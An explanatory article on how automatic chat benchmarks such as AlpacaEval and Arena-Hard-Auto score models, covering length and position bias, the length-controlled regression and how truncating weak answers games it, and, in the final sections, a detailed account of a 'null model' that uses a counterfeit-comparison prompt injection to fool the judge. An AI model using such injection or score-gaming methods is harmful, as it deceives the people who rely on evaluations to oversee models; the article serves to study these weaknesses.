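# Gaming length-controlled automatic chat benchmarks

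## How automatic chat benchmarks turn a judge's verdicts into a score

An automatic chat benchmark uses one language model, the judge, to evaluate another model's answers. The developer of a new model runs it on a fixed list of questions, and the judge compares or grades the answers. The benchmark combines the judge's verdicts into one score, and public leaderboards rank models by it. AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench are widely used examples. Researchers built them because open-ended requests, such as writing a travel blog post, have no answer key, and because paying people to compare answers is slow and expensive.

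The score is meant to approximate human readers' preferences, but it can also rise for reasons that have little to do with better answers. Most of those reasons come from what text the judge sees, the order in which it sees it, and how the software converts the judge's reply into a number.

### One comparison in AlpacaEval 2.0

AlpacaEval began at Stanford as a development tool for Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval's test set as 805 instructions chosen to resemble what people typed into Alpaca's web demo. One is "How did US states get their names?"

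The evaluated model writes an answer to that question. The judge compares it with an answer from the baseline model, a November 2023 preview version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, whose answers to all 805 questions the benchmark keeps on file. The software inserts the question and both answers into the judge template, a fixed prompt instructing the judge to choose the output a human would consider best and reply with only its identifier, "m" for the first answer or "M" for the second. The software randomly chooses which answer goes first. According to PyPI's *AlpacaEval* page, it derives this random choice from the question, so a rerun produces the same order, and different models' answers to the same question appear in the same position.

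The judge is GPT-4 Turbo again, the same model as the baseline. It produces a single token (the unit of text, a word or part of one, that a language model emits at each step). Before choosing a token, a language model assigns a probability to every candidate, and the software looks at the probabilities of "m" and "M" instead of just recording the winner. Suppose the evaluated answer sits under "M" and the judge gives "M" a probability of 0.7. The question then adds 0.7 to the evaluated model's total, where a plain vote would have added 1. Two identical answers count as 0.5 each. Writing $p_i$ for the evaluated model's share on question $i$, the raw win rate is

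$$\text{raw win rate} = \frac{100}{805}\sum_{i=1}^{805} p_i .$$

A model that matches the baseline scores 50%.

The question about the states also suggests what can influence a verdict. The documentation on PyPI includes the result for this question from a variant of the judge that explains its choices. GPT-4 lost outright to GPT-4 Turbo, and the explanation cited the winner's bold headings and wider range of examples. It didn't mention that the two answers gave different meanings for the name Alabama.

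A full run costs less than $10 and takes under three minutes. Human annotators cost the project $300 per thousand comparisons and needed about ten hours. They were not obviously more reliable either. The GPT-4 judge in the first AlpacaEval agreed with the majority of human annotators 69.2% of the time, while a single annotator agreed with the majority of the others 65.7% of the time. That first version used an older and weaker baseline model, against which GPT-4 won 95.3% of comparisons, so better models could not score much higher. Version 2.0 replaced the baseline in January 2024.

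### Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to collect harder questions. The researchers started from 200,000 queries on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A language model scored each query on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge. After discarding low scorers, the researchers sampled two queries from each of 250 topics. The resulting 500 prompts lean towards technical problem-solving.

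Arena-Hard-Auto also compares each answer with one from a baseline model, originally the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Unlike AlpacaEval's judge, its judge first writes its own solution to the prompt, then rates the pair on a five-step scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. A heavy defeat therefore lowers the score more than a narrow one. The judge sees every pair twice, once in each order, which makes 1,000 verdicts per model. A Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for estimating strengths from pairwise results, converts the verdicts into a win rate against the baseline model. The software also computes a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the verdicts. Li and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one model at $20.

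MT-Bench, the oldest of the three, usually grades each answer on its own instead of comparing it with a baseline model's answer. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories. One asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades the answer to each turn out of 10, and the score is the average of the 160 grades. Grading answers singly is simpler than comparing them, but the researchers expected it to miss small differences between two models and warned that absolute grades are likely to shift when the judge changes.

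### Length, position and injected instructions

Judges tend to prefer long answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested this with 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then pasted the reworded copy in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and the first version of Claude preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 8.7% of the time.

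Crude repetition is an easy case, though. When ordinary answers differed noticeably in length, AlpacaEval's original GPT-4 judge chose the longer one 68% of the time, and human annotators did so 64% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the human majority in 62.2% of cases. Length therefore carries some information about which answer people prefer, at least when nobody is trying to exploit it. Dubois and colleagues say this is why AlpacaEval's designers originally did not correct for the judge's preference for longer answers.

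The judge's preference for long answers became a problem once AlpacaEval turned into a public leaderboard. Developers could raise a model's score by making it wordier, and the more they did so, the less a long answer indicated a good one. To correct for this, AlpacaEval has by default used the length-controlled (LC) win rate since March 2024. It estimates the win rate a model would have had if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. A regression produces this estimate by adjusting the verdicts the judge has already given, so the judge doesn't need to reread the answers.

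Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of its position in the prompt. To measure it, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases, favoured the first answer in 30% and favoured the second in 5%. The first Claude was consistent in only 23.8% of cases and favoured the first answer in the rest, apart from a few replies in the wrong format. This is a demanding test because even a person might struggle to tell such similar answers apart, and the bias should matter less when one answer is clearly better. The direction of the bias also depends on the judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that under AlpacaEval's template, GPT-4 Turbo often favoured the first answer,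 while Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct strongly favoured the last.

AlpacaEval randomizes the order of the two answers, so this bias should roughly cancel across its 805 questions, although it may still make any single verdict wrong. Arena-Hard-Auto addresses the bias within each pair by judging it in both orders. But in *Judging the Judges* (2026), a comparison of ways to reduce judges' biases, swapping positions lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 11.1 percentage points on a set of adversarial pairs, and two other judges also got significantly worse.

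Prompt injection exploits a more basic property of language models. A model receives its instructions and the material it should work on as one stream of text, and it has no sure way of telling them apart. It may therefore follow anything in the material that looks like an instruction, such as an order hidden in an email it was asked to summarise. In a chat benchmark, the material includes the evaluated answer, and the developer who wants a high score controls that answer. AlpacaEval's template puts each answer between quotation marks, but those marks are only more text, and the template is public, so anyone can see what will surround an answer. Zheng, Pang and colleagues used this knowledge to build a "null model", which returns the same text for every question and reached an LC win rate of 86.5%.

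### What a high score is worth

Much of the appeal of automatic benchmarks is their speed. They can score a new model on the day of its release, whereas Chatbot Arena typically needs weeks or months to collect enough human votes to place it. Zheng, Pang and colleagues argue that because a high win rate brings publicity, developers may be tempted to manipulate it. To enter the AlpacaEval leaderboard, developers need to do little more than generate the answers, run the judge and submit the files, and the maintainers rerun only a few entries themselves.

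Dubois and colleagues report that the ranking by LC win rate has a correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order. Still, AlpacaEval's maintainers recommend the benchmark only for quick checks during development and advise against relying on it for decisions such as whether to release a model.

### The benchmarks in 2026

AlpacaEval is no longer under active development. Sources give different dates for the last change to its code repository. The open-source project index ecosyste.ms lists 27 December 2024, but from data it last updated in March 2025. OpenTrain AI's *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* page, checked on 2 August 2026, gives 9 August 2025. Beam's *tatsu-lab/alpaca_eval* profile labels the project "stale" and puts the last commit about a year ago. The documentation's list of major updates ends with the introduction of LC win rates in March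 2024.

Researchers keep using it all the same, above all in work on preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers where one is marked as better. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) and *LSC-DPO* (2026) both make the LC win rate their main AlpacaEval figure, and *AERO* (2026), from November, relies on it as its primary external test. The correction can decide which method comes out ahead. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) compares methods for training the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the original GPT-4 Turbo preview as judge:

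| Training method | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, the standard method | 47.5 | 48.2 | 2,000 |
| UIDPO, the new method | 44.8 | 49.0 | 1,825 |
| SimPO, as reproduced | 47.4 | 51.9 | 1,861 |

UIDPO has a lower raw win rate than DPO, but its LC win rate, which a regression adjusts for length, is 0.8 points higher. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), also from November, reports a standard error of up to 1.9 points for its raw win rates. It also points out that the much smaller error AlpacaEval prints beside the LC win rate (at most 0.26 in that study) describes the fit of the regression, not sampling error. Two methods that answer the same 805 questions share some sampling error, so the uncertainty about the gap between them may be smaller than 1.9 points suggests. Still, a 0.8-point lead is weak evidence for ranking one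 method above another, and a trick that adds two or three points would be enough to reorder many such tables.

The name "AlpacaEval 2.0" no longer guarantees a particular judge either. *S-SPPO* (2026) reports results under both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* uses GPT-4o, which is also the teacher and one of the opponents in that study. The paper cautions that its scores are not comparable with the public leaderboard and that the 0.98 correlation was established for a different set-up. Changing the judge can change the bias that needs correcting. When *Judging the Judges* tested judges on artificially expanded answers, three favoured the longer version, Claude mildly favoured the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

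Arena-Hard-Auto has changed more. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* page describes a version 2.0 with 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, and names GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. The benchmark also offers style control, which adds terms to the Bradley–Terry calculation for answer length and for the density of headings, bold text and lists. Li and colleagues modelled it partly on AlpacaEval's length correction. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses version 2.0 with GPT-4.1 as judge and controls only for length. *AERO* uses the 500 original prompts, also with GPT-4.1 as judge, and controls for both length and formatting. Its method has the highest raw win rate, but after style control the methods' confidence intervals overlap substantially, and the starting model ranks above two of the trained ones.

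*LSC-DPO* reports a similar result. It used GPT-4.1 to judge preference-optimised models released by the SimPO team on both versions of Arena-Hard-Auto. All of them scored below the model that had not yet had preference optimisation, although the same methods do well on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. Perhaps GPT-4.1 gives less credit for whatever the training added, or perhaps the training caused losses that show up on harder prompts but not on easier ones. The paper left Arena-Hard-Auto out of its main evaluation because of reproducibility problems and kept the other two benchmarks.

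## The length correction and how length alone can game it

Dubois and colleagues estimate the win rate at equal length by fitting a logistic regression, which predicts a probability from several features, to the judge's verdicts. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares training on AI feedback with training on human feedback, had already used the same kind of model for this purpose, but with human verdicts.

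### The regression term by term

Take an evaluated model $m$, a baseline model $b$ and a question $x$, and let $d$ be the length of the evaluated model's answer minus the length of the baseline's. The regression predicts the judge's preference for $m$ as

$$\operatorname{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\tfrac{d}{\sigma}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{question}}\Big).$$

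The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-t})$, turns any number $t$ into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, positive numbers become more than 50% and negative numbers less.

The model term is one number per evaluated model. It represents the judge's general preference for that model over the baseline, after adjusting for length and the particular question.

The length term divides the difference $d$ by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function then maps the result to between −1 and 1. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets 0.76, and an answer two standard deviations longer gets 0.96, so extra length beyond that hardly changes the prediction. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ sets how strongly length affects the verdict for this model.

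In the question term, $\gamma_x$ measures how difficult the question is for the baseline, and the $\psi$ values set how much that difficulty affects the evaluated model's chances. For instance, the baseline may be much better at coding than at other tasks. The term accounts for some of the variation between questions, which makes the other estimates more precise, but it doesn't correct a bias.

Dubois and colleagues chose the formula so that the result still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models turns a score of 30% into 70%.

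Length-Controlled AlpacaEval fits the regression in two stages. It first fits all the leaderboard's models together, more than 120 of them, to estimate the difficulty of each of the 805 questions. It then keeps those difficulties fixed and fits the remaining coefficients separately for each model, so that the predictions best match the judge's verdicts on that model's answers. Adding a new model therefore leaves the older scores unchanged. It also means that a developer's own answers determine the length coefficient that the benchmark applies to them.

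To get the LC win rate, they set the length difference to zero, which removes the length term, and average the predictions over all questions:

$$\text{LC win rate}=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{logistic}\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big].$$

Suppose that for one question the question term is zero, the model term is −0.2, and the length term is −0.6 because the answer is much shorter than the baseline's. The logistic function turns the sum, −0.8, into a prediction of 31%. Removing the length term leaves −0.2 and raises the prediction to 45%. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much judges' verdicts vary, points out that the correction adjusts the overall win rate but doesn't change any individual verdict.

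The reasoning comes from causal inference. Dubois and colleagues assume that a model affects the verdict directly, through the quality of its answers, and indirectly, through features such as length. They want to keep only the direct effect. They state as a simplifying assumption that users want to compare the two models as if their answers were equally long. They also say that they tested the method only on AlpacaEval, with fairly simple English instructions and one judge prompt, and that it does not address other problems with using a language model as judge. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* adds that any correction of this kind depends on the regression accurately capturing the relationship between length and preference.

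### Asking for shorter or longer answers

Before the correction, one sentence in the prompt could greatly change a model's score. Dubois and colleagues asked several models first to be as concise as possible while still giving all necessary information, and then to answer with as much detail as possible.

| Model | Concise prompt: raw / LC | Standard prompt: raw / LC | Detailed prompt: raw / LC |
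|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo preview (the baseline) | 22.9 / 41.9 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 64.3 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 13.7 / 23.0 | 18.3 / 23.7 | 24.6 / 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 9.4 / 21.6 | 15.8 / 30.2 | 23.2 / 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 18.2 | 15.7 / 25.3 | 24.4 / 30.3 |

For GPT-4 Turbo the range shrank from 41 points to 10, and for Mixtral it almost disappeared. It shrank much less for the other two models. Claude 2.1's range went from 15.2 points to 12.1, and asking it for more detail still added 5 points to its LC win rate. Some of that gain may be deserved, since a model asked for detail may include something useful it would otherwise leave out.

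The researchers summarize sensitivity as the standard deviation across the three prompts divided by the average score. The correction lowered this figure from 25% to 10%, or from about 21% to about 6% according to the documentation on PyPI. Both are drops of more than half, but because the correction also raised most of these scores, the relative measure shows a larger improvement than the change in points does for models like Claude 2.1.

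The leaderboard changed as one would expect if some developers had been benefiting from long answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers averaging 1,140 characters, compared with 2,049 for the baseline. Its score rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and it climbed 20 places. An open model tuned by the company Snorkel, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With only 38 models in the comparison, the evidence for that improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07).

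### Truncating the weaker answers

The correction introduced a new way to game the benchmark, which Dubois and colleagues tested. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but its LC win rate was 25.9% when the regression was fitted without regularization of the length coefficient.

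For example, suppose a developer leaves a tenth of a model's answers intact, all as long as the baseline's, and reduces the rest to fragments. The judge gives each intact answer a 60% preference and each fragment 1%, so the raw win rate is 6.9%. Ignoring question difficulty, a regression can fit these verdicts perfectly with a model term of 0.4, which gives 60%, and a length term of −5 for every fragment, which lowers the prediction to 1%. The length term then accounts for all of the fragments' lower preference. Setting it to zero raises their predicted preference to 60%, so the LC win rate is also 60%.

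That estimate wrongly assumes the missing answers would have been as good as the surviving ones, even though the developer kept the best and cut the rest. The error can't be detected from the data, because the short answers are exactly the ones that lost their comparisons.

The remedy was regularisation, which penalises large values of a coefficient during fitting. Dubois and colleagues applied a weak penalty to the length coefficient, so that the fit accounts for poor results through the model term first and uses length only for what is left over. In the invented example, suppose the penalty limits the length term for the fragments to −2. The best-fitting model term then drops from 0.4 to about −1, and the LC win rate falls to 27%, well below 60% but still about four times the raw figure. In the real experiment, regularisation reduced the LC win rate from 25.9% to 12.2%.

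A stronger penalty would reduce it further, but would also weaken the correction for every model, because the LC win rate approaches the raw win rate as the length coefficient approaches zero. A model that isn't gaming the benchmark, but whose short answers lose because the judge favors long ones, can produce much the same pattern of lengths and verdicts as a truncated set. The regression uses nothing else about the answers, so no setting of the penalty can reliably separate the two cases. Dubois and colleagues kept the penalty weak enough to have no perceptible effect on ordinary models.

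Even so, this attack would not have helped anyone climb the leaderboard. Three versions of GPT-4 had LC win rates between 30.2% and 38.1% there with their answers intact, so even the unregularised 25.9% was worse than answering normally. The attack raised the score only relative to the raw win rate of the same altered answers. The attack matters because a submitter could influence the correction itself by choosing which answers to shorten.

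### Two simpler corrections

Dubois and colleagues compared their method with two proposals from AlpacaEval's users. The length-balanced win rate splits the questions into those where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and those where it is shorter, and averages the two groups' win rates. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. In the table, prompt sensitivity is the relative spread across the concise, standard and detailed prompts, and the last column shows the gain over the raw win rate for the truncated answers.

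| Score | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Prompt sensitivity | Gain from truncation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled, regularised | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Length balancing failed badly because it weights both groups equally, however few questions they contain. After truncation, hardly any answers are longer than the baseline's, but those few are among the best and determine half the score. A gain of 40.8 points puts the truncated set at about 44.5%, higher than any of the three intact GPT-4 versions scored on the length-controlled leaderboard.

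Splitting answers by length can also fail without any cheating. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project that fine-tuned open models for medicine, checked its results on pairs of similar-length answers. Four of its models typically wrote 2.4 to 3.9 times as many words as the models they were built from. That left only 6 to 50 questions with similar-length answers, too few for a useful check.

Length normalisation was least affected by truncation. It makes one adjustment to the overall win rate, so a set that loses almost every comparison gains little, and 3.7% rose to only about 7.3%. Dubois and colleagues still preferred the regression, despite its somewhat greater exposure to truncation, because its result can be read as a win rate, it estimates a defined causal quantity, and it did slightly better on the other two measures.

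### Choosing the best length

A developer can take advantage of length without damaging any answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, describes a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to follow word limits. The researchers gave it the AlpacaEval questions and set a limit for each by scaling up or down the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. The LC win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the scale.

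Without any limit, the same trained model scored 26.5%, so the best limit added roughly 2.5 points. That gain is small compared with the swings in raw win rate, but about three times UIDPO's LC lead over DPO. It is also hard to call this cheating, because the answers are real attempts at the question and a word limit changes what a model includes as well as how much it writes.

The paper's deeper objection is that many questions have no single correct length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff might call for a few sentences on a phone or several pages in a research tool. The LC win rate uses the baseline's length as the standard, whether or not it suits the question. The researchers propose putting a word limit in each question instead, with an automatic loss for any answer that exceeds it. This removes the benefit of padding, but the test then also measures whether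 models keep to a word limit, which the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo failed to do on 49.3% of the questions.

### Later tests

These experiments date from 2024 and used models of that time. Hu, Song and colleagues tested a wider range of lengths in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024, final version 2025). They had the GPT-4 Turbo preview answer the AlpacaEval questions in five different word-count ranges and compared these answers with its usual ones, which average 364 words.

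| Requested words | Average words | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

The LC win rate is far steadier than the raw one up to 800 words, though the model can still gain 4.3 points over its usual answers by writing about twice as much. In the longest range the LC win rate drops to 36.2%, while the raw win rate falls by only about four points. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent, which may explain the raw drop. The much larger LC drop probably has a statistical cause. When nearly every answer is far longer than the baseline's, tanh is close to 1 on nearly every question, so the length term acts like a second constant beside the model term. It is then hard to determine from the verdicts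 how much of the model's success belongs to each term, and the prediction for equal lengths is based on almost no answers of equal length.

Hu and colleagues also asked 25 tech workers familiar with language models to compare answers. They preferred GPT-4's concise answers to the usual baseline's only 10.8% of the time, while the LC win rate was 35.2%. Hu and colleagues treat this gap as evidence against the correction, but a gap is to be expected because the LC win rate isn't meant to predict how people judge answers of unequal length.

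A fairer comparison uses their own alternative, AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a baseline answer from the same word range. People then preferred the concise GPT-4 answers 29.6% of the time, much closer to the LC figure. The correction looks worse for the other two models tested. Concise answers from Llama-3-70B won 7.2% of length-matched comparisons judged by humans but had an LC win rate of 25.7%, and for Qwen1.5-72B the figures were 8.6% and 31.0%. For these models the regression seems to score short answers too high, even judged by its own aim. However, the two methods are not exactly equivalent, because AdapAlpaca uses a shorter baseline answer, whereas the regression estimates how a longer answer by the evaluated model would do.

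AdapAlpaca's win rates stayed within about one point of human win rates in these tests. It should also resist truncation, because a truncated answer would be compared with a short but complete one and lose. *Judging the Judges* supports this. When one answer in a pair was a truncated version of the other, every judge tested picked the complete one at least 88% of the time.

More recent work suggests that conclusions can depend on the choice of correction. *Pinned and Still Unstable* rechecked published AlpacaEval findings in two ways, by keeping only answers within 25% of the baseline's length and by fitting a logistic adjustment for each model. The surprising finding that Qwen3-Next-80B beat the larger Qwen3-235B held up under both methods and all three judges, although Qwen3-Next-80B also wrote longer answers. In another comparison, the order of the models changed with the judge and the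 method.

### Fixed penalties

Some newer benchmarks avoid fitting a separate length coefficient to each submission. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of medical answers, grades each answer against a list of criteria and then applies the same length adjustment to every model. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula as

$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c\,(\ell-2000),$$

where $s$ is the original score on a scale where 1 is full marks, $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters and $c$ is $2.94\times10^{-5}$. Every 1,000 characters above 2,000 therefore cost about 2.9 points out of 100. Truncating weak answers can't change $c$, so the attack on AlpacaEval's regression has nothing to work on. The most that an answer can gain by being short is 5.9 points, the credit for writing nothing at all.

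Developers respond to the penalty. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system whose builders added instructions to cut filler but keep essentials such as drug doses and warning signs. Average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the paper reports a better score. Under the formula, the shorter length alone would add about 4.7 points if the answers still met the same criteria. This is arguably what the penalty is for. Cutting too much hurt the score, since the system's answers under 2,000 characters scored lowest on average.

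Evaluators still have to choose a sensible size for a fixed penalty. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimates the effect of length by having models answer at different levels of verbosity and comparing their average scores and lengths. Because the evaluators create the differences in length, a developer cannot deliberately make the short answers worse. But the method requires running each model under several prompts, whereas AlpacaEval's correction works from a single file of submitted answers.

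## How a constant response can beat real answers

Every correction described so far relies on the judge comparing the two answers. In October 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues showed that a submission can prevent this. Their null model is a few lines of code with no parameters to train. It ignores the question and always returns the same text. For example, a null model that returns "Pick me!" would give that reply to "How did US states get their names?" and to AlpacaEval's other 804 questions.

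A null model makes a clean test because there is little doubt about the score it deserves. A model that gains points from longer answers may partly deserve them, but a fixed text that answers nothing should lose to a real answer practically every time, so almost any points it wins are the judge's error. The researchers assume that human readers would give it a win rate of zero. They didn't run that experiment, but the assumption is hard to dispute.

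### What the cheater knows

A threat model sets out what an attacker knows and can do. Here, the cheater can send prompts to the judge through its provider's public interface and read the replies, as any paying customer can. The cheater cannot see the judge's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and so must find out by trial and error, rather than by calculation, which changes to a text would move the verdict.

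The cheater also has to submit one text for all 805 test questions without seeing any of them. AlpacaEval's questions are public, but the researchers chose not to use them because a text that works on unseen questions would also threaten a benchmark that kept its questions secret. A text tuned on the test questions would show only that people can cheat when they know the questions in advance. The truncation attack on the length correction needed much more information, since the developer had to know which answers had beaten the baseline's before deciding which ones to truncate.

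The main experiments do assume that the cheater knows the judge template and which model acts as judge. AlpacaEval publishes both.

### Asking for a high rating

The researchers first had ChatGPT write dozens of texts meant to persuade the judge, and the paper lists sixteen. Two contain instructions for the judge to output a particular identifier. One is a checklist with ticks beside accuracy, relevance and completeness. Others cite updated evaluation standards or guidelines from a "lead evaluator", or include praise for their own clarity.

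According to Zheng and colleagues, the judge gave these texts win rates of less than 1%. Of the four texts for which the paper gives an LC win rate, the checklist had the highest, at 0.6%. An order to choose "M" got 0.0%.

Even if GPT-4 Turbo had always followed that instruction, the null model would have won only about half the comparisons, because its text is labeled "m" when it comes first in the prompt and "M" when it comes second. The score of 0.0% means that GPT-4 Turbo hardly ever followed the instruction.

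Three published attacks on language-model judges did no better when the researchers adapted them to a null model. In the first, by Chen and colleagues, a language model writes the manipulative text, much as ChatGPT did here. This attack reached an LC win rate of 0.6%. The second, by Raina and colleagues, builds a phrase from an English word list by keeping whichever words raise the score. The third, by Shi and colleagues, normally uses gradients, which measure how a small change in each part of the text would affect the judge's output. Computing gradients requires the judge's parameters, so the researchers had to use random search instead. The second and third attacks both scored 0.0%.

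These figures don't mean that the original attacks are useless. Earlier attacks of this kind mostly add a manipulative phrase to an answer that already addresses the question. Here the phrase alone had to beat a complete answer from GPT-4 Turbo.

The failed texts all leave the judge with the real question, a relevant answer and an irrelevant one, and flattery or pressure does little to change which answer is better. The approach that worked changes what the judge appears to be comparing.

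### A counterfeit comparison

AlpacaEval's template looks like structured data, with headings, brackets, quotation marks and a label for each answer. Ordinary software would use a parser to separate the fields by these marks, and a careful programmer would make sure that a quotation mark inside an answer could not end the field early. AlpacaEval's judge has no parser. It reads everything as one stream of text and has to infer where each answer ends from the appearance of that text, part of which the cheater wrote.

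Zheng and colleagues exploit this with what they call a structured response. It begins as though the submitted answer had already ended. It then dismisses the comparison above it and presents another in the template's format, with a new question that calls for an empty answer and two new answers that are both empty. The real end of the template, which contains the instruction to name the better model, follows as if it belonged to this fake comparison.

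In the earlier example about the states, the prompt still contains the user's question and GPT-4 Turbo's full answer about where the names came from. But if the deception works, the judge's verdict is about a different question, which no user asked. The software can't detect this. It reads the probabilities of "m" and "M" and adds the result to the null model's total like any other.

This is a form of prompt injection that works more by misleading the judge about its task than by giving it orders. The researchers describe the judge as confused in its "syntactic analysis" of the template, but this is an interpretation, since AlpacaEval's judge replies with one letter and gives no reasons. The scores allow two checks on it, one using the order of the answers and the other using weaker versions of the text.

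### Why random order does not help

AlpacaEval orders the two responses randomly, so the label the judge must choose for the null model to win depends on the null model's position, but its text has to be the same in both. The structured response works in both positions because a different error favours it in each.

Consider first the case where the null model's response comes second and is labelled "M". The judge reads the baseline's real answer, then reaches the counterfeit comparison and disregards what came before. It then seems to be comparing two identical empty answers to a question that called for nothing. GPT-4 Turbo often favours whichever answer comes first. The counterfeit comparison lists the labels in reverse order, with "M" first, so this position bias leads the judge to choose the null model's label.

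When the null model comes first, its label is "m", and the baseline's real answer appears under "M", after the counterfeit pair. An instruction to disregard earlier text can't remove this later answer, but the answer now seems to be M's response to the counterfeit question. That question called for no output, and M has apparently written several paragraphs about the names of states, so the judge marks M down for disobeying and chooses "m".

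In this second case, the baseline model gains nothing by answering well, because a good answer breaks the counterfeit rule just as a poor one does. The error must also outweigh the judge's preference for the first answer, because the first label in the counterfeit pair is still "M", which now belongs to the baseline.

Randomising the order of answers is a sensible remedy for ordinary position bias, but the software can shuffle only the genuine answers. The cheater sets the order inside the counterfeit pair and keeps it the same for every question. Position bias therefore helps the null model whenever it comes second, and the other error helps it when it comes first.

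The null model's scores support the claim that it wins from both positions. Each position occurs in roughly half of the comparisons, so a text that worked in only one could hardly get a raw win rate above 50%. The handwritten structured response reached 59.5%. Even with full marks in one position, it must have averaged at least about 19% in the other. A later version reached 76.9%, which requires at least 54% in its weaker position. The true split may be more even in both cases.

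### The scores

The handwritten text achieved an LC win rate of 76.8% without any automated search. The researchers then added a string of tokens before it and optimized the string by random search, using questions from a different public dataset. This raised the LC win rate to 86.5%. They compared both versions with the best leaderboard results recorded before 1 October 2024. For verified entries, an AlpacaEval maintainer generated the answers and ran the evaluation, while community entries rely on the submitter's own run. The best verified entry's scores match those listed for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o in Klu's guide to the benchmark, *What is AlpacaEval?*. The best community entry's scores match those of a system built on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google.

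| Entry | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Questions won, of 805 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null model, handwritten text | 76.8 | 59.5 | 517 |
| Null model, after random search | 86.5 | 76.9 | 676 |
| Best verified entry | 57.5 | 51.3 | 433 |
| Best community entry | 78.5 | 77.6 | 640 |

The last column is derived from a variant of the win rate, also reported by Zheng and colleagues, that counts each verdict as a whole win or a whole loss. By that count, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the optimised text to its own answer on about 676 questions.

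The handwritten version beat the best verified entry by 19.3 points but fell 1.7 points short of the best community entry. With random search, the null model beat the community entry by 8 points in LC win rate but remained slightly behind in raw win rate. The length correction raised both versions' scores substantially, adding to an advantage that the judge's errors had created.

The handwritten version is arguably more troubling than the one that uses random search. Random search requires many queries to the judge and produces a string of nonsense that a reader would notice at once. The handwritten text required only knowledge of a public template and of how GPT-4 Turbo tends to misread it. It still outscored every verified model on a leaderboard where a few points can determine which training method looks best.

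### How much the imitation matters

The researchers also tested two simpler versions of the handwritten text. All three versions dismiss the comparison above and include the same counterfeit question and pair of empty answers, but they differ in how closely they copy the surrounding template. The full version repeats the template's headings and the standard sentence that introduces a question and its answers. The intermediate version leaves out some of this framing, and the simplest leaves out more.

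| Imitation of the template | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Questions won, of 805 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16.9 | 5.8 | 41 |
| Medium | 38.8 | 18.3 | 140 |
| Full | 76.8 | 59.5 | 517 |

The raw win rate roughly triples at each step. All three versions order the judge to disregard the real comparison, so that order alone does not explain the increase. One of the failed persuasive texts also told the judge to ignore the directions above, then ordered it to choose "M". Success seems to depend on whether the material after such an order looks like a genuine part of the judge's task.

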